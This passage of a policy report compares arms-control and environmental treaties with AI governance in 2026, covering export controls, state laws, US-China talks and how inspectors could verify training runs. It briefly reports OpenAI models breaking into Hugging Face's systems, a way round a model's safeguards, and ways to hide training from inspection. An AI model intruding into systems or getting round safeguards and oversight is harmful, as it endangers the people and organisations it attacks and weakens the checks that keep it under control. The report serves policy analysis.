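The value of the deal is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. In a hypothetical example, the deal is worth 20, and a year of secret work costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing weapons worth 100. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 8, so deterring it requires at least a 40 per cent chance of exposure. Success would itself expose the cheating, which accounts for 10 of those 40 percentage points, so the rival's intelligence agencies need a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the weapons were worth 300, cheating would bring an expected gain of 28, more than the whole value of the deal, and even certain detection would not deter it.

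The model helps explain why the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, since its leaders valued the weapons and were unlikely to be caught. It does not explain why they signed it, because Coe and Vaynman count only agreements that both sides keep.

Mitchell's comparison of two rules for oil tankers is still the best evidence that checks improve compliance, but detection does not always restore compliance. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. By contrast, CFC-11 emissions fell soon after scientists exposed illegal production in China, probably because the Chinese government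 cared less about those factories than Russia did about its missiles.

Countries can also comply without good checks, as they probably did during the nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961. The case for verification would be weaker if archives one day showed that rivals obeyed other uncheckable bans for decades while still wanting the weapons. Widespread evasion of a rule as easy to inspect as the one on tankers' ballast tanks would also weaken it.

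### Acting early, and acting at the right stage

Congress required double hulls when owners were about to order ships that would last 20 years or more, and the United States took its proposal to the International Maritime Organization three months later. Delay put the United States at a disadvantage in the nuclear trade, where French and West German companies had become competitors by 1978.

Acting early did not help the EU with genetically modified crops. Its approval rule came six years before large-scale planting, but American farmers had other customers and the EU still wanted their soya. An early rule seems to help only if it affects what companies build for every market.

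For weapons, the stage of development may matter more than the year. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) compares Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons with two later initiatives. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet halt lasted 19 months, and in that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The United States was partway through developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up.

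In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied within seven days with cuts of his own. Both countries were finishing their modernisation programmes. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off. This also fits the 1969 case, when the United States had shown that biological weapons could work but had only a limited stock and little use for them.

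But much else had changed by 1991. The Soviet Union was short of money, relations were far better, and Bush had sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him before making the announcement. In 1985, Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before announcing his halt on testing, which convinced American officials that the offer was propaganda. The halt failed at first but helped revive talks on testing, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two older treaties that limited underground explosions. The 1991 exchange was faster than any in the table, but no treaty ever covered the cuts to short-range weapons.

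The stage of development would look much less important if a state halfway through a major weapons programme matched a rival's halt and had no other way to continue the work.

### Would accidents have been enough?

Disasters can produce treaties without any national rule to copy. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of an accident and one on helping the affected country. Neither required changes to reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced no treaty, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 led only to a non-binding plan.

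Accidents alone did not bring in double hulls. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz spilled about six times as much oil off Brittany as the Exxon Valdez later did in Alaska, yet governments did not jointly require double hulls until 1992, after the Exxon Valdez spill and an American law. After the Prestige spill, Spain and France took their own action against single-hull tankers alongside the EU's, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-842*. In both cases a disaster led a large market to make a rule, which then put pressure on everyone else. The National Academies concede that the American law's effects are hard to separate from other influences.

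The nuclear suppliers' agreement of 1992 helps separate the two causes. Suppliers adopted a list of dual-use goods, which was aimed at what Iraq had done, but they also adopted the American condition, which would not have stopped Iraq. This suggests that the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme was not the only influence. The discovery helps explain why they acted in 1992, and the older American rule explains part of what they chose. Earlier changes also partly explain the date, since West Germany had already moved towards the condition before anyone discovered the programme.

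The claim that disasters determine when countries reach international agreements would be undermined if records showed that governments had settled on an agreement before the disaster. If disasters often led to equally demanding treaties in fields where no country had acted first, the claim that national rules supply the content of these agreements would look weak.

### Substitutes and self-interest

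Each Soviet-American treaty in the first table left both countries another way to meet the same military need. They could still test nuclear weapons underground after 1963, and they kept those weapons when they gave up biological ones. In the oil tanker case, shipyards already knew how to build double hulls. Perhaps these agreements succeeded because they required little, and the unilateral steps made no difference.

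The CFC case fits this explanation less well. Sunstein links American industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes, but DuPont made its largest investments only after a treaty had become likely. A substitute for the dangerous activity makes a rule easier to accept. In encryption, however, the substitutes were foreign versions of the product the United States was trying to restrict, and alternative suppliers make a rule easier to evade.

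Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol changed behaviour much at first. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994) tested whether countries cut CFCs in the late 1980s only as far as their own interests justified. It found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts, and concluded that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative.

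Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, traced a later version of this result to poor data. Many emission figures were estimates, and the estimation method probably created a false link between income and emission cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures countries had reported to the United Nations, the link failed the test. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only the older figures to act on.

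The reply is reasonable if the question is what governments believed, but Wagner's figures are better evidence of what countries did. The dispute also concerns only the early cuts, not the later complete phase-out. Sunstein gives self-interest most of the credit but still thinks the treaty was necessary, because developing countries wanted payment and American producers wanted a worldwide market for substitutes. To support his emphasis on self-interest, he points out that the United States led on ozone but resisted the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which he argues offered it high costs and low benefits.

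A country that moves first is in a stronger position if it would keep its rule even when no other country adopts it. The United States kept its own hull rule after an international one was adopted. MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* reports that the head of the US delegation said the country fully supported the principles of the new regulations. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* quotes a speaker who said that every other member had voted to allow designs the United States rejected. Commitment makes a rule last but doesn't make it attractive to other countries. The United States was equally determined to keep its liability rules, and no other country copied them.

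If each country's reported emissions tracked its own interest just as closely after the Montreal Protocol as before, that would support the argument that the treaty was largely symbolic. The argument would be weaker if reluctant countries made expensive cuts only once the trade bans or payments applied to them.

### What fourteen cases can support

Fourteen cases are too few to separate this many causes. If an analyst scores each case yes or no on six factors (leverage, verification, timing, a shock, available substitutes and the first mover's willingness to act alone), there are 64 possible combinations, and at least 50 have no case. The 1963 test ban, for example, had a shock, an alternative to the banned tests and a reliable way to detect violations, and an analyst can't tell from that case alone which of these mattered most.

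The cases are also not independent, because the United States moved first in eleven of the fourteen and its officials learned from earlier attempts. Stevis doubted that DeSombre's findings about American environmental law would hold for less powerful countries, and the same doubt applies here.

Historians also tend to pick cases because they know the outcomes. A better method is to start with a list of attempts, whether or not they succeeded. DeSombre did this by working from acts of Congress, and Rose compared six American offers of military restraint, some of which failed. Bidgood and Revill warn that their own three cases produce hypotheses, not general rules.

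Failures are harder to list because many leave little trace. In February 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States did not take up the offer, and Russia ended the pledge in August 2025. The arms control analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill, argues that the pledge still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. A list of treaties would leave out this pledge. If most forgotten pledges had the same features as the successful ones, those features would explain much less than they appear to in the table.

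The Cold War cases also apply only partly to AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they are useful for working out what inspectors need to see and what else inspections would reveal, but less useful as models of strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race may see no comparable reason to stop.

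## American AI rules and international talks in late 2026

In late 2026 the United States had no federal law on frontier models for other countries to copy. California and New York had passed their own laws. The federal government relied on a presidential order asking developers to cooperate, a secret framework, and export controls, which it had used in June to withdraw two models. It had also agreed with China to discuss AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, even as President Trump told other governments that he opposed strong regulation.

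### Biden's order and the institutes that outlasted it

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The department proposed detailed rules for both in 2024 but never finalized them.

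Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and work out how to measure their risks. Britain announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Nine countries and the EU were members, but China was not. The members planned to test models together and compare their methods, but none committed to regulating AI.

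Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it and two months after the San Francisco meeting. This ended the order's reporting duties, but the institutes survived. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's became the AI Security Institute. CSIS sees the new names as part of a wider move away from the language of AI safety. CAISI kept working with companies, and by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test models before release.

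Other governments could therefore rely on American technical cooperation more than on an American rule. A country that set up an institute in 2024 still had a counterpart in Washington two years later, but one that passed a reporting law because it expected the United States to keep its own would have been left regulating alone. American laws are harder to undo than executive orders, because a president can cancel an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

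### State laws that Washington wants to override

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents.

| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
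| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

Stricter proposals have mostly failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Legislators in California and New York also considered compulsory outside audits but dropped them, although Illinois kept them in a similar bill that it approved in 2026. CSIS finds that the bills that became law mostly matched what companies already did. Other governments could therefore copy these laws easily, but doing so would change little.

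A US state can enforce its AI law only against companies that do business there, so California's law does not apply to a Chinese laboratory that serves only Chinese customers. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties. Only the federal government could adopt state AI laws as an American negotiating position, and it has been trying to get rid of them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that called for a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined ways to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws it considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's AI requirements stand until a court or Congress removes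 them. On oil spills, Congress took the opposite approach to the White House proposal and protected states' stricter liability rules.

### A voluntary review that companies hesitate to refuse

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, said the government was considering an order that would keep such models from release until developers had proved them safe. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much weaker. It told federal agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

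1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

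Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly bars using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. As the legal site Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. The order sets no duties for foreign developers and does not mention agreements with other governments.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing law to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

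According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent legal process.

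The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. It received permission for a wider launch in early July.

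Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who can use them early and when companies can release them. After Anthropic lost two models overnight, OpenAI had good reason not to risk refusing a "voluntary" request.

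Conner works for a think tank that often criticises the Trump administration, but the administration's own words support him. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The main difference from ordinary licensing is that applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, went to court to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

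Other governments cannot copy the framework because they cannot read it. Conner also asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Some European lawmakers called the American power over access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. In the 1970s, several European countries built their own uranium enrichment plants because they no longer wanted to depend on American fuel.

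The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed that the United States can cut foreign users off from its best models, but this gives it leverage only if the alternatives are much worse. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had tried to use closed American models to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the closed models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open Chinese model.

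### Two bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law that partners could read and that a president could not cancel alone. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but still let them regulate how people use it. In return, the draft would place binding federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue, foreign or American, would be exempt even if its model were just as capable.

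The draft also covers international cooperation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Parts of the industry and some members of Congress oppose it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers did not expect it to pass the House.

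Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. An American pause would not by itself stop developers in China, who would gain more from continuing the longer the pause lasted. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

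Neither proposal has become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but held no second round before Biden left office. The Trump administration resumed talks in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the two teams' talks on economic and trade issues as candid and constructive.

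Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington, and their governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both accounts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
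| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The difference in names is partly cosmetic, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the two governments could also disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

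The agreement commits the two governments to holding another exchange and setting up the channel, but it does not oblige either one to restrict or test a model or to let the other side inspect anything. Neither government has explained which incidents would require a warning. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

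Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to the hotline in June 1963, seven weeks before they signed the test ban treaty, and the hotline agreement placed no limits on their weapons. A warning channel can still be useful when neither side wants an accident. But it depends on each side reporting its own failures, and a government may not want to tell a rival that it has lost control of a model or that the model has a weakness.

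No public sign had emerged by early December that the November round had taken place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries had begun the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without defining it.

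That would be more than an incident channel, but the report came from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, and didn't list the guardrails. Neither government is known to have published a list. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a friendly meeting that left large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the meeting. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, thought both governments might start with farm trade because it was easier to agree on than AI.

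In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that governments must not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology. This was a criticism of measures such as the American chip controls, which Xi wanted Trump to loosen. If China makes access to chips a condition for safety rules, the United States will have to decide whether it wants those rules more than its chip controls.

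### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four parts, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

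- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

So far the Compact commits only Britain, and only to seeking an agreement. Britain has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and it has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. A G20 declaration would not be legally binding even if every member signed it.

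Burnham was also responding to an attack on the British welfare department's computer systems, which he said appeared to have involved AI. The attack may increase British public support for the Compact but is unlikely to alarm Washington or Beijing as much.

The G20 works by consensus, so the Compact needs American support. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

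The Trump administration has been more flexible in private talks than in these speeches, as Roytburg points out. It proposed incident warnings to China in the same week that Trump attacked global controls at the UN. California already requires incident reports, New York will require them from January 2027, and Anthropic had to promise reports of malicious activity to get its models back. Washington could therefore accept reporting more easily than any other part of the Compact. Independent checks would be harder to accept because the United States keeps its own standards for reviewing models secret.

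## What a US AI framework would need to bring others in

Other governments could copy a federal AI law, but they would not necessarily have a reason to. In the earlier cases, governments followed when refusing was worse for them than complying, or when they already wanted the rule. The United States has strong leverage over its allies on AI and much less over China, and it has little time to use that leverage.

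### Who needs American chips and models

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, but China relies more on weaker ones.

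Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A federal law that applied to these companies wherever they built would therefore cover most of the world's compute before any other government acted. By comparison, the 1978 aerosol ban covered less than half of world CFC use.

A law that applied only to data centres on American soil would be easier to escape. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but describes that lead as fragile. Gulf states are trying to attract developers, and such a law would give companies another reason to build there.

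Allies that want their own data centres have few alternatives to American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Chips are also scarce because new factories take years to build. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage.

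China needs the chips even more, but the United States has already used most of this leverage for another purpose. It restricts sales of the best chips regardless of what China does about AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A threat to cut China off would therefore add little. To get China to accept safety rules in return for chips, the United States would have to offer to sell it more of them, and many people support the controls because they keep China behind.

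China has also found ways around the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute.

Estimates differ on how far China's AI models lag behind American ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts China's best models "several months or more" behind. A Stanford University study from April 2026, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead". The Stanford comparison also covered research output and citations, so Brookings is probably a better guide to the models themselves. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign company that wants to run a model on its own computers would be about as far behind the best American models.

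For many customers, a model that is several months behind is good enough. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but revenue understates their reach because anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Some American companies already use Chinese models. A country that rejected American conditions on closed models would lose quality and convenience, but it could still get capable AI.

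### Copying a limit or profiting from it

Simmons's theory suggests asking whether other countries would gain by copying an American limit or by ignoring it. With AI, the answer depends on what the limit covers.

Other governments can easily copy a rule that keeps advanced models away from terrorists, because no government wants terrorists to have them. GCSP reports that in May 2026 Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol for this purpose. A rule that stops American companies from selling a useful capability, such as finding security flaws, is harder for other governments to copy because it sends customers to foreign competitors.

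Limits on developing more powerful models fall between these two. They cost a country an economic and military advantage, but they also protect it if the models are dangerous to their own makers. A government that cares only about its own interests might compare:

expected gain from continuing = advantage − chance of losing control × damage

In an invented example, a government values the advantage from continuing at 10 and the damage from losing control at 200. It gains by continuing as long as it thinks the chance of losing control is below 5 per cent. If stopping would also let a rival get ahead, a loss the government values at another 20, it will continue up to 15 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent, it would stop only if its rival also stopped. An accident that raised both governments' estimates from 3 to 10 per cent could therefore make a mutual limit possible without any change in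 American leverage.

Governments show some signs of shared concern about AI. GCSP finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It says the last of these is the most disputed. In September, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of a "growing need" for cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called on the US and China to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

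China gives up nothing by making these statements, and a country that is behind benefits if the leader slows down. Restrictions that Chinese developers place on themselves are better evidence. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has a framework that requires it to test models for extreme risks before releasing them. But this is only one laboratory's framework, and it doesn't show that the Chinese government would accept a limit on the country's most capable models.

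### What inspectors could check today

A very large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips:

chips needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second. If chips average 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 of them. They would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices and draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

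*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most set lower thresholds than existing laws do, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold covers more models that might be dangerous, but a cheat needs far less hardware to cross it. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 325 chips, worth around $10 million, which would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre.

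*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* deals with this by controlling small groups of chips. The draft was published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take five years to reach the limit. This would require inspection on an enormous scale, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000.

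Chip counts are a good place to start because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, where customs records can capture them. Customs records can also expose smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz treats this gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The method can find only goods that one country recorded and the other did not.

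Chip counts are still far too rough to rule out a secret training run. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The difference between those two figures would be enough chips for 40 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. By July 2026 Epoch AI had catalogued more than 60 giant AI data centres, operating or under construction, three of them in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together these sites accounted for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, so the catalogue did not cover most of it. Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site it ranks as the world's largest.

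Finding a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The draft treaty would make developers report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it started, hand over the training code, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Inspectors could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With the code, the data and two checkpoints, they could repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result, which no international body has the right to do today.

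Models are already tested before release, but the tests cannot show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can alter its results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute says its own tests cannot certify safety. If a model fails to help with a bioweapon under careful testing, it is probably safe in that respect. But a model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to a terrorist.

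METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR got a high level of access and published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and describe the missing material in general terms.

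This arrangement shows that an outside inspector can judge a developer without publishing its secrets. The same method would be harder to use between rivals because readers of the assessment have to trust METR, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American group that could not show its evidence. A Chinese inspector with the same access would learn what Anthropic wanted to hide. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between verification and secrecy in arms control.

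| What to check | Method | Available in late 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Customs and production records | Yes | Smuggled and unrecorded chips |
| Large data centres | Public catalogues, satellite and heat images | Yes | Smaller sites |
| Where a chip is | Signed, timed replies from the chip | Proposed in Congress | Disconnected chips |
| Size of a training run | Code, data and checkpoints | Only if the developer cooperates | Undeclared runs |
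| Dangerous abilities | Tests before release | Yes, through national institutes and outside groups | Abilities the tests miss |
| Better training methods | None that is reliable | No | Nearly everything |

Better training methods are probably the most serious gap, because they let a developer build the same model with fewer chips, and a new method may fit in a few pages of code. Inspectors also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, or find everyone who trains it further.

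### How much changes during negotiations

METR also measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. It gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached about 27 hours.

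The double-hull rule took about 19 months to go from American law to international agreement. Over the same period at METR's rate:

19 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.3 doublings, and 2^5.3 ≈ 39

Task length would grow from 27 hours to about 1,050 hours, or half a year of full-time work. The next table shows the same calculation for other agreements.

| Agreement | Lag | Doublings | A 27-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
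| Test ban, 1963 | 56 days | 0.5 | 38 hours |
| Chip controls, 2023 | 112 days | 1 | 55 hours |
| Double hulls, 1992 | 19 months | 5.3 | About half a working year |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | 28 months | 7.8 | About three working years |

The Montreal Protocol's lag of nine and a half years would allow almost 32 doublings, but that number has no practical meaning because a trend of this kind is unlikely to last that long. Even the 19-month figure is uncertain, because time horizons describe software work better than danger and METR finds the newest models increasingly hard to measure.

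Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If that continues, a forecast based on a constant doubling time will underestimate progress.

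Hardware changes quickly too. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, world capacity would grow six- to sevenfold during a 19-month negotiation, and an inventory taken at the start would cover only about 15 per cent of the capacity that existed when governments signed.

Negotiators could respond by putting fewer numbers in the treaty itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for governments to review the compute threshold at least once a year, and another to revise it every couple of months. An annual review would let more than three doublings pass between meetings. The draft treaty lets its agency's director change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The tacit amendment procedure for tanker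 rules is a milder version of the same idea.

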